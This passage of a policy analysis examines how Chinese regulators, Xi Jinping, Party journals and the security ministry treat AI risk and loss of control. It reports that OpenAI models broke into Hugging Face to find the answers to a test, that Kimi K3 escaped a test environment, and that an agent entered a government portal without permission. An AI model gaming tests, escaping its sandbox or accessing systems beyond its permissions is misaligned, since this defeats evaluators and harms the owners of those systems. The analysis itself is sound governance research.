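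Despite the new dangers, TC260 still calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The same sentence describes risk prevention as the "starting point" and the goal, so officials can cite it in support of either, although only innovation and development are called "first". The framework also calls for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision and make mistakes without the usual consequences. It reserves prompt action for risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development". The equivalent passage in version 1.0 did not mention human survival and development.

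### From guidance to obligation

DataGuidance's *China* points out that version 1.0 was neither a mandatory law nor a national standard, and version 3.0 isn't mandatory either. But Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) and thinks regulators may measure companies against it. This is plausible, given how much power the CAC has over who may launch a chatbot. A company that ignored the Framework would break no rule, but it might face difficult questions from the officials handling its file.

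Standards are the firmer way to turn the framework into obligations. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. The plan included frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grades depend on how capable a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 1.0 had sorted risks by type without grading them, although it suggested stricter treatment for systems above a certain level of computing power, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) explains.

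Standards for familiar risks were finished fastest. Within a year of version 1.0, TC260 had completed standards on labelling AI-generated content, whereas the national standard for testing chatbots dropped an earlier passage about AI that copies or modifies itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers a later standard on AI emergency response and a new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law. The law is binding, but the new clause leaves most of the Framework non-binding.

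Officials admit that the tests are incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC centre that helped draft version 3.0, said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure how strong a model's safeguards are. In the same article, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system, in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. China hasn't proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated.

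On 8 May 2026, before version 3.0 of the framework appeared, the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued separate guidelines for agents, the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions. The ministries treat loss of control as a near-term risk in everyday agents, listing "operational loss of control" as a security risk beside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software flaws.

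The Wire's *China's Landmark Framework for Agentic AI and Why It Matters* calls the guidelines the first comprehensive national "statutory framework" for agents. "Statutory" is wrong because the guidelines are implementation opinions, which are policy documents that steer officials and companies, and no legislature passed them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* explains their importance better, saying that Chinese regulators had begun to treat agents as future digital infrastructure rather than as one more use of a chatbot. Although they are not law, the guidelines carry more weight than TC260's annex because three powerful agencies signed them.

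A comprehensive AI law would be stronger than any of these texts, but progress towards one has been slow. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature's later programmes were vaguer. Scholars have written model laws in the meantime. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who led one of these efforts, wants the State Council to have a legal "safety valve", a power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI under strict conditions. The power would also cover models still in the laboratory, which the 2023 rules exempt. But Zhou concedes that Chinese legal scholars don't agree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

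In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official in charge of AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. That legislation could be a series of narrow rules or one comprehensive statute, and either might not cover the most capable models.

### How a ministry's think tank ranked the risks

Some of the state's own experts give loss of control a fairly low priority. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025, two months after version 2.0. CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology behind them. It gave loss of control over a self-aware, human-level AI "medium-low priority", rating the severity as very high but the near-term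 likelihood as low. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium, because they happen often, though they do less damage.

CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but its practical work focused on harmful code. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without any changes. CAICT also observed that foreign safety tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mostly check whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

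The ranking and the Framework conflict less than they seem to. TC260 lists risks without saying which should get money and staff first, whereas CAICT had to choose. TC260 and CAICT also belong to different parts of the state.

The ranking may also be out of date. CAICT based it on low likelihood, months before models broke out of their test environments and into real companies. According to an August 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the organisation's risk indices had risen "severalfold" as several models crossed a key threshold. By CAICT's own method, agents that escape their controls should now rank higher. Self-aware machines could stay roughly where they were, since none of these incidents required self-awareness.

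### Chinese or foreign readers

If TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, its warnings about loss of control could be meant to make China look responsible. If it writes for Chinese officials and companies, the warnings are better evidence of what the regulator's experts believe and which rules will come next.

The framework may be written partly for foreign readers. TC260 said it wrote version 1.0 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and to build consensus among governments, and every version has an official English text. SESEC, the office of a European standards expert in China, thought version 1.0 was neutral and adaptable enough for other countries to adopt. Geopolitechs saw version 2.0 as part of a move "from a domestic focus to an international presence". In version 3.0, TC260 promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's new intergovernmental body. Version 3.0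 was also conveniently timed, appearing shortly before Chinese and American leaders were due to discuss AI.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was aimed mainly at a domestic audience. The Framework had already led to Chinese standards. The CAC had also released it during cybersecurity week, a domestic event, instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. There, China presented a different initiative, about spreading AI through the economy. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event a year later. SESEC, though interested in foreign adoption, also expected new Chinese standards to follow the Framework.

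The framework is better read as domestic guidance than as diplomacy, mainly because so much of it would have no diplomatic use. It includes, for example, advice on poisoned agent memories and badly labelled training data. Even the complaint about export controls matters in practice to Chinese companies, which version 1.0 told to consider the security of their chip and software supplies. But the passages on global consensus do seem intended for use abroad.

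The Framework may not achieve much diplomatically. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while China's leading AI companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even Elon Musk's xAI. It suggests a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans. If so, an ordinary disclosure rule would do more for China's credibility than another yearly list of catastrophic risks.

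## Xi Jinping and the Party journal Qiushi on AI escaping control

Chinese ministries plan around what Xi Jinping says more than around the dangers that the state's technical experts list, so it matters when and how he addressed AI escaping control. Chinese speakers at the United Nations raised the subject well before he did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That same month Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Council that AI might drive humanity extinct. Both statements appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. MIRI chose encouraging remarks, so the collection is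 poor evidence of how often Chinese officials talk this way.

### Xi's words in 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI. The Politburo holds such sessions about every six weeks, each on a single subject. An outside expert gives a lecture, the leaders discuss it, and Xi speaks. The lecturer at this session was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The only earlier session on AI was in October 2018.

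Xinhua's public summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about competition. Xi wanted China to face up to the gap with its competitors, master high-end chips and basic software, and achieve superiority in AI. In the one paragraph on risk, he said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. He called for faster lawmaking and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

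"Controllable" (可控) can describe AI that obeys people, but Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina that it can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. Xi meant a preference for Chinese technology when he asked, in the same speech, for "autonomously controllable" hardware and software.

Another session, in November 2025, dealt with control of the internet. CSET's translators, introducing Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session* (2025), judged that Xi saw AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online. If they are right, the worry he voiced two months later probably went beyond the old one about online speech.

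Xi gave two relevant speeches in January 2026 that are easy to confuse. On 20 January he opened a course at the Central Party School for ministers and provincial leaders. His main subject, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan* (2026), was the economy. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reports that he also called AI "epoch-making". The New York Times report in The Star adds that he compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned that China must not let it "spiral out of control". He told officials to anticipate problems and act early.

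Ten days later Xi addressed the Politburo on "future industries". In the full text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), he listed "technology getting out of control" (技术失控) among several new risks, beside ethical failures and the misuse of data. The summary released at the time, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) reproduces, mentioned only "related risks" in place of this list. *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, printed the full speech four months later. Whoever edited the summary may just have been saving space, but foreigners who rely on these summaries can miss a change in a leader's language for months.

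Xi gave a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, and Xinhua published the full text that day. Near the beginning he asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" He wanted laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that AI is "always under human control", and towards the end he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

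Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. The Star's account of the January speech at the Party School casts doubt on that, though the reporters may have applied to AI a remark Xi made about technology in general. Either way, he had now used the phrase in public, before foreign guests, in a text that any Chinese official could quote. He also made safety the second of his four main points. Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of their speeches or mention it only out of duty, as Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group observed in the same DigiChina forum.

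Xi ended his point about human control of machines by urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) described this as a renewed objection to American curbs on sharing technology. Xi wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability", and gave no hint that anyone should slow down.

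The specialists DigiChina asked disagreed about the reasons for the new language. Lu thought Chinese decision-makers had seen the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged, and were taking it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. She also thought China needed to show that it shared other countries' concerns if it wanted to lead on AI. Arcesati saw no clear sign that the leadership worries about alignment as safety researchers define it, that is, whether an AI system pursues the goals people intended. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicted that companies would face more testing of their models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what they may release.

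### The commentary on the Hugging Face break-in

A week after the speech, the *Qiushi* website posted *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (Zhong Yan, 2026). The article begins by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

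Zhong identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model, and explains that the researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to measure their maximum capabilities. Zhong compares the models to a student who climbs out of the examination hall and searches the drawers in the teacher's office for the answers.

Any Western safety researcher would recognize the explanation that follows. Zhong retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up the Earth without bearing anyone ill will. Zhong then argues that even if every sentence an AI system produced were safe, what it finally does might not be, because hundreds or thousands of small steps can add up to a path its designers never imagined. This argument is awkward for a Chinese regulator because the national standard for chatbots tests answers to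 individual questions, and a model could pass it easily and still do what OpenAI's models did.

Zhong cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who said in Shanghai in 2025 that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of getting completely out of control. Zhong also mentions Elon Musk, who shares the worry, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who is sceptical. Zhong sides with Hinton and Musk, writing that a growing number of people regard loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction.

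Zhong blames government policy for the break-in, arguing that the European Union regulates AI so strictly that it hinders innovation, while the United States leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong says the American approach makes it very likely that AI will go out of control, and cites the break-in as proof.

It is weak proof, because OpenAI's models escaped during a safety test, and China's 2023 rules for chatbots wouldn't have covered that test either. They exempt work that a company doesn't offer to the public. A few weeks later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 also got around a test environment. Zhong could fairly reply that a country can have better rules for agents without yet having them for laboratories. But the commentary makes only general recommendations. Zhong wants leading companies to be prudent and fit their models with guardrails, and wants agents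 to have defined powers and leave a record of what they do. Zhong also rules out refusing to develop or use AI.

By September, after a United Nations scientific panel had examined the case, state television was less interested in blame. China Central Television (2026), in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？*, told viewers that the incident had happened in the United States but that all countries probably had to answer the question it raised. It also reported that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for health insurance statistics without permission in June. Zeng Yi said that AI learns unscrupulous methods from the many human examples online and may use them to solve a problem without meaning to harm anyone. On this account, any model that learned from the internet could have the same fault, whichever country it came from.

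### The essay signed Qing Yuan

*Qiushi* itself, as opposed to its website, addressed the subject in issue 22 of 2026, dated 16 November, days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance", appeared under the name Qing Yuan (青原). The journal gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, so the name could belong to a scholar, an official or a group of editors, and attributing the essay to a particular faction or ministry would be a guess.

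The journal's own handling of the essay is better evidence of the essay's standing. On 27 November the website ran two long extracts, one on the dangers and the other on the remedies. It credited Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, who had edited Zhong's commentary in July, with planning both. The first extract includes the passage on human survival word for word. The passage was therefore not an editing oversight, and since the website repeated it after the Shenzhen meeting, it probably wasn't written only with that meeting in mind. None of this connects the essay to Xi or the Politburo.

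Near the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders, Qing Yuan calls it "more alarming still" that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free from human constraints" (脱离人类约束). Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI "may develop goals that do not match human expectations", and that there "could even be major safety risks that threaten human survival".

Qing Yuan states the claim about frontier models as fact and the other two only as possibilities. The essay names no model, though OpenAI's are the obvious candidates. An intelligence explosion is a still hypothetical stage at which recursive self-improvement becomes too fast for people to keep up with. *Anquan* appears here too, in "safety risks", but there is little doubt about its meaning, because the danger comes from goals that the AI develops by itself, with no criminal or foreign government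 involved. This is very close to what Western researchers call misalignment, the worry that Arcesati could not find in Xi's speech.

In his Shanghai speech, Xi had mentioned loss of control but not a threat to human survival. Qing Yuan's essay was meant to explain the speech, but it went further on this point.

All this takes up one sentence of 75 Chinese characters, about 2% of an essay of roughly 4,000. Earlier, the essay says that advanced agents already show signs of continually evolving by themselves, and that traditional evaluation methods can't easily predict what they will be able to do.

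The same paragraph on cross-border risks gives more space to other dangers. Deepfakes and biased algorithms cause "cognitive manipulation" (认知操纵), which Qing Yuan calls an existing threat. The examples all date from 2026 and give no names or places. They are faked recordings of political leaders, doctored historical footage, and false content that criminals mass-produced with open-source tools to stir up opinion in several countries. Qing Yuan also says that criminals used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities, and that automated command systems in war leave less time to decide, so a machine's mistake can quickly escalate a conflict. The mention of open-source tools is unexpected in a Party journal because China firmly promotes open models.

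Qing Yuan also discusses the divide between rich and poor countries, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital in the field. The essay doesn't make clear where China stands in these figures, since China calls itself a developing country but has many large models. Qing Yuan argues that poor countries lack computing power and data in their own languages, and therefore also lack a say when others write the rules.

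Qing Yuan criticizes existing institutions because a global standard can take years to negotiate, forums duplicate each other's work, and governments interpret agreed principles differently. The worst problem, in Qing Yuan's view, is mistrust between major powers. The essay complains that "individual countries" impose export controls and form exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. According to the essay, this mistrust has held up control of military AI, sharing of open-source technology, and joint assessment of risks.

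Despite fearing for human survival, Qing Yuan recommends leaving those joint assessments until later. Cooperation would start with subjects that are easier to agree on, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust for harder ones. This is a sensible way to deal with a rival if there is plenty of time. But Qing Yuan doesn't acknowledge that an intelligence explosion would by definition leave very little time, or that cooperation on flood warnings wouldn't make a frontier model safer.

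The essay also doesn't call for slower development. Qing Yuan complains repeatedly that technology is advancing faster than the rules, but considers only speeding up the rules, not slowing the technology. Qing Yuan wants developers to share tools for detecting risks and tracing software flaws, regulators to use AI themselves, and industry to have "reasonable room" to experiment. The essay also calls for safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but doesn't specify where to draw them. It ends by borrowing Xi's image of AI as a fine horse, which people must ride well.

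### What the essay changed

Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong. His claim depends on the outlet as well as the wording, since Chinese scientists had said stronger things for years. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, which is no less authoritative, had also printed a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. But Zeng was speaking as a scientist, whereas the warning in the *Qiushi* essay is in the article's own voice, as part of its explanation of Xi's ideas.

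It also differs from an essay by Yang Jianlei that the *Qiushi* website had carried five months earlier, in June. In the essay, which came from the sister magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang dismissed panic about machines replacing humans as a "fog" of misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. AI, Yang wrote, was a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own. Arcesati mentions another essay, published in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi's July speech, in which human control meant, more broadly, preserving human judgement and power. The journal's editors evidently allow more than one view. The November essay therefore looks less like settled doctrine, though it is the most recent of the three and the only one the site is known to have followed with extracts.

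The argument that policy has not changed rests on the proposed remedies. Most of them, including the monitoring and early warning systems, are Xi's from July, some almost word for word. Those systems had already appeared in the summary of his speech to the Politburo in April 2025. In a year and a half, the description of the danger had become much more alarming, but the proposed response had barely changed. Lu noted in July that China still made only modest demands on the developers of the underlying models. Officials also remained hostile to slowing AI development, which some Western researchers think the danger calls for. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an October column for Bloomberg, Thorbecke (2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and regarded calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

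Sheehan's reading is compatible with the sceptics', because he was judging the essay's language and they are judging policy. The essay makes it safer for Chinese officials and scholars to discuss human extinction, since they can now cite *Qiushi*. That could later help officials who want stricter rules for frontier models, because they need approved language to make their case. But the 2023 rules still exempt models that are not offered to the public.

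## The state security minister's warning of September 2026

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's intelligence service and secret police, and is far more senior than Qing Yuan. On 13 September 2026, two months before *Qiushi* printed Qing Yuan's warning about human survival, the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace* (中国网信) published Chen's essay *全面筑牢人工智能安全屏障 推动人工智能健康有序发展* (roughly, "Build a strong security barrier for AI and promote its healthy and orderly development"). Caixin reposted it the same day. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called the essay one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen describes those dangers quite differently from Qing Yuan and does not include human extinction among them, as Catherine Thorbecke pointed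 out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

### The six risks

Chen begins with Xi's guidance on AI, which he sets out in eight points. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, the second point makes innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". Chen also calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". Only later does he list the risks, in this order:

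| Risk | Who or what causes the harm, in Chen's account |
|---|---|
| 1. Threats to political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives |
| 2. More powerful cyberattacks | "Some countries and organisations" |
| 3. Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies and careless Chinese users |
| 4. Unequal technological development | Countries that already lead in AI |
| 5. Strain on the governance of society | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal data and outdated laws |
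| 6. A new kind of warfare | Whoever has the better algorithms |

The Party has long used "hostile forces" (敌对势力) to mean foreign governments and domestic opponents that it believes want to bring it down. Chen writes that these forces use deepfakes, AI-generated text and images, and automated accounts to mass-produce political rumours cheaply and turn people against each other. He describes this as "public opinion warfare" and "cognitive warfare" against China, and as a direct threat to its political, institutional and ideological security, three categories that largely overlap.

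The passage on hostile forces in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) does not name any of them or describe an incident. It says that by June 2026 more than 500 million people in China were using AI products, and models there were handling over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. These figures measure overall AI use, so they do not show how many rumours people have made with it.

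Even so, the worry is reasonable. The CAC's tests limit what a Chinese chatbot will say to the public, but someone abroad can write a political rumour with a foreign model, or with a Chinese one they have downloaded and retrained, and post thousands of versions of it.

Chen is more specific about cyberattacks. He names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which finding software flaws becomes an industry, attack and defence are automated, and AI is used to fight AI. He writes that some countries and organisations can now find flaws in bulk, combine them to get through a network, and carry out complex break-ins. In his view, attackers therefore need less skill and money, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen didn't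 accuse anyone of using either model against China.

Western governments have said much the same. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could reshape cyber operations within months. Martin writes that reported software flaws have since reached record levels, but that cyberattacks haven't risen in proportion.

Chen does not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies. Days before his essay, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Their involvement supports Chen's claim that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs, but it also shows that attackers can be Chinese.

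The passage on espionage is closest to the ministry's daily work. Chen writes that foreign agencies use AI to gather state data, trade secrets and personal information from the internet and to build profiles of people. He also blames Chinese users who enter sensitive material into foreign AI products, sending it abroad. He warns that outsiders could remotely take over the device permissions of tools like the agent OpenClaw, nicknamed "lobster" (龙虾) in China, or extract the user's private information.

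The fourth risk is a complaint about the United States, though Chen writes only of "countries concerned". Chen says they use their lead in theory, model design and computing power to restrict others in the name of national security. Their methods include company blacklists, export controls, monopolies over industry standards and "closed-source ecosystems", in which developers keep their models to themselves. Business Standard connects this with Xi's objection in July to stretching the concept of national security. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so the complaint also favours their way of doing business. It doesn't fit well with Chen's previous paragraph, which warns Chinese users about foreign AI products and an open-source agent.

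The fifth risk is the vaguest. The minister warns that opaque algorithms and poisoned data may increase existing prejudices, that the misuse of personal data may destroy users' trust, that nobody knows who is responsible for automated decisions, and that laws and ethical rules can't keep up. The minister's paragraph doesn't mention job losses, which had worried other parts of the government for two years.

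In the passage on war, Chen sounds more like a strategist than a critic, and a Chinese general could easily read it as a reason to buy more AI. Chen argues that whoever has algorithms that perceive, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He cites the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran, where AI helped to combine intelligence, choose targets and support decisions, and concludes that AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one.

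### Why Chen worries about people

None of the six risks is that AI escapes human control, though three phrases come close. The first is AI fighting AI, but both systems presumably serve someone. The second is automatic decisions, which raise the question of whom to blame. The third is "lobster", where the danger is that an outsider takes over the agent, not that the agent acts on its own.

The ministry's job explains much of this. It can arrest a spy, or warn an official who pastes a secret document into a foreign chatbot, but it has no comparable way to deal with a model that pursues a goal nobody gave it. Chen also invokes Xi's holistic approach to national security, with its fear of Western subversion. AI gives suspected subversives better tools, so an official trained to think this way will naturally ask who is using it.

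But a ministry that worries about critical infrastructure has reason to fear any AI agent that breaks into a power grid, whether or not someone told it to. Chen almost certainly knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without instructions, yet he wrote instead about what American hacking models could do in the wrong hands. He may have been leaving loss of control to the CAC, which released version 3.0 of its safety framework the next day and covered the subject much more fully. His list is therefore weak evidence that the leadership dismisses the danger, and stronger evidence that the security services don't yet consider it their responsibility.

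Chen had used a similar list before AI was his main subject, in a long article on national security as a whole, published in *Qiushi* on 15 April 2026. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) summarises the article's six categories of threat as foreign-backed subversion, coercion by hegemonic powers, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. All six come from people or governments. The September warning repeats subversion, espionage and the technology contest with AI added, as well as the passage on Iran, with almost the same list of military uses.

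In April Chen also wrote that the war had shown AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and "human civilization", referring to armies' use of AI. He wanted national security work to move from reacting to threats towards early warning, rapid response and "proactive shaping", which Trivium took to mean that Beijing would keep building up leverage over other countries. In September he mainly added the warning about AI that finds software flaws in bulk, citing two American products as evidence.

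### What Chen proposes

Chen mostly proposes changes to how the government itself works. According to China Daily, he wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, and a platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warnings. He also wants more research into chips, software and the basic principles of AI. The research would do little against deepfakes, but it would make China less dependent on the countries he accuses of monopoly.

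Chen's most significant request is to speed up work on specific laws covering the research and development of AI as well as its use. A law on research could cover models still in the laboratory, which the 2023 rules leave out. He might want such a law for quite different reasons, such as preventing leaks and espionage.

Internationally, Chen opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers" and wants open rules. Martin reports that Chen calls AI an "international public good" that should help poorer countries close the "intelligence gap". He does not ask anyone to build AI more slowly in these proposals.

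### The American call to slow down

On 12 September, the day before Chen's essay appeared, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within days. Chen didn't mention the proposal, and Bloomberg found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

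Amodei also wanted to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted Washington to stop chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, and to crack down on distillation. If all this worked, he expected it to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

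The *Global Times* answered with an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true purpose was to curb China's AI, protect American dominance and shut China out of global governance. The tabloid attacked Amodei most loudly, but it also accepted that control of AI could be lost. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes the editorial's argument that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

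The Foreign Ministry's response carries more weight. On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026).

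The Chinese version of Guo's remarks suggests that he objected mainly to the claim that China is dangerous. 第一财经 reported that the question was about American companies that call China's AI a threat, and that Guo criticised people who spread "threat narratives of every kind" (散播各种威胁叙事). Thorbecke interpreted his remarks more broadly, as a rejection of Silicon Valley's fears that AI could destroy humanity.

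The next day, Bloomberg asked for clarification, including on whether AI could help someone make biological weapons. Guo gave a much milder written reply, published in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He said that because AI was developing "at an incredible speed", governments should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". On weapons, he promised only in general terms to prevent "abuse and misuse". He added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

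Stan reports that the commerce ministry also condemned Amodei's essay. This looks like a mistake, because the *Global Times* says the ministry made its remarks some days before the essay came out and that they were about distillation.

### The Chinese case and the replies to it

Chinese critics had good reason to suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay months behind and lose its chance to catch up during the years that Amodei considers decisive. With tighter chip controls, it would fall further behind. Amodei himself had said that he wanted to preserve the American lead.

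In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang mainly criticised Amodei for contradicting himself. Xiang said Amodei concedes that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, yet asks for measures to slow China down and widen the gap. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic has a commercial motive, because cheap Chinese open models are taking business from closed models like its own. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought companies gain from making AI look dangerous. He argued that if governments believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Liu still said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

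The suspicion predated the warning. In May Anthropic published a policy paper that urged Washington to take tougher measures against Chinese AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) complained that the paper should have recommended dialogue. In July the Global Times editorial *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026) argued that Americans treat AI like a nuclear weapon, so they count any other country's progress as their own loss.

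Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond state media. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in China that week. Liu doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the best AI open and cheap, and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. But the post also contains a good argument for slowing down together. Liu expects AI to match Liu's own programming work within a year, but keeps building it because other companies would do so anyway: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

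One of the weaker Chinese arguments appears in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown both want to contain China. There is some truth in this, since House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. But if calls to slow down and calls to speed up both count as containment, then any American proposal would.

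Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the companies couldn't be sincere because they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but a company that fears losing to its rivals might do all this and still prefer that everyone slow down.

Some American critics agreed with parts of the Chinese case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, made the opposite complaint to China's, arguing that the plan would help China. Leavy's objection applies to a slowdown by American companies alone, which would help China catch up, while China's applies to chip controls, which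 would hold it back.

Amodei combines them because a company with a rival close behind can hardly slow down without losing first place, and a longer lead would give it more time to be careful. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China refused to slow down. To a Chinese official, though, the same reasoning means that China must fall behind so that America can be cautious.

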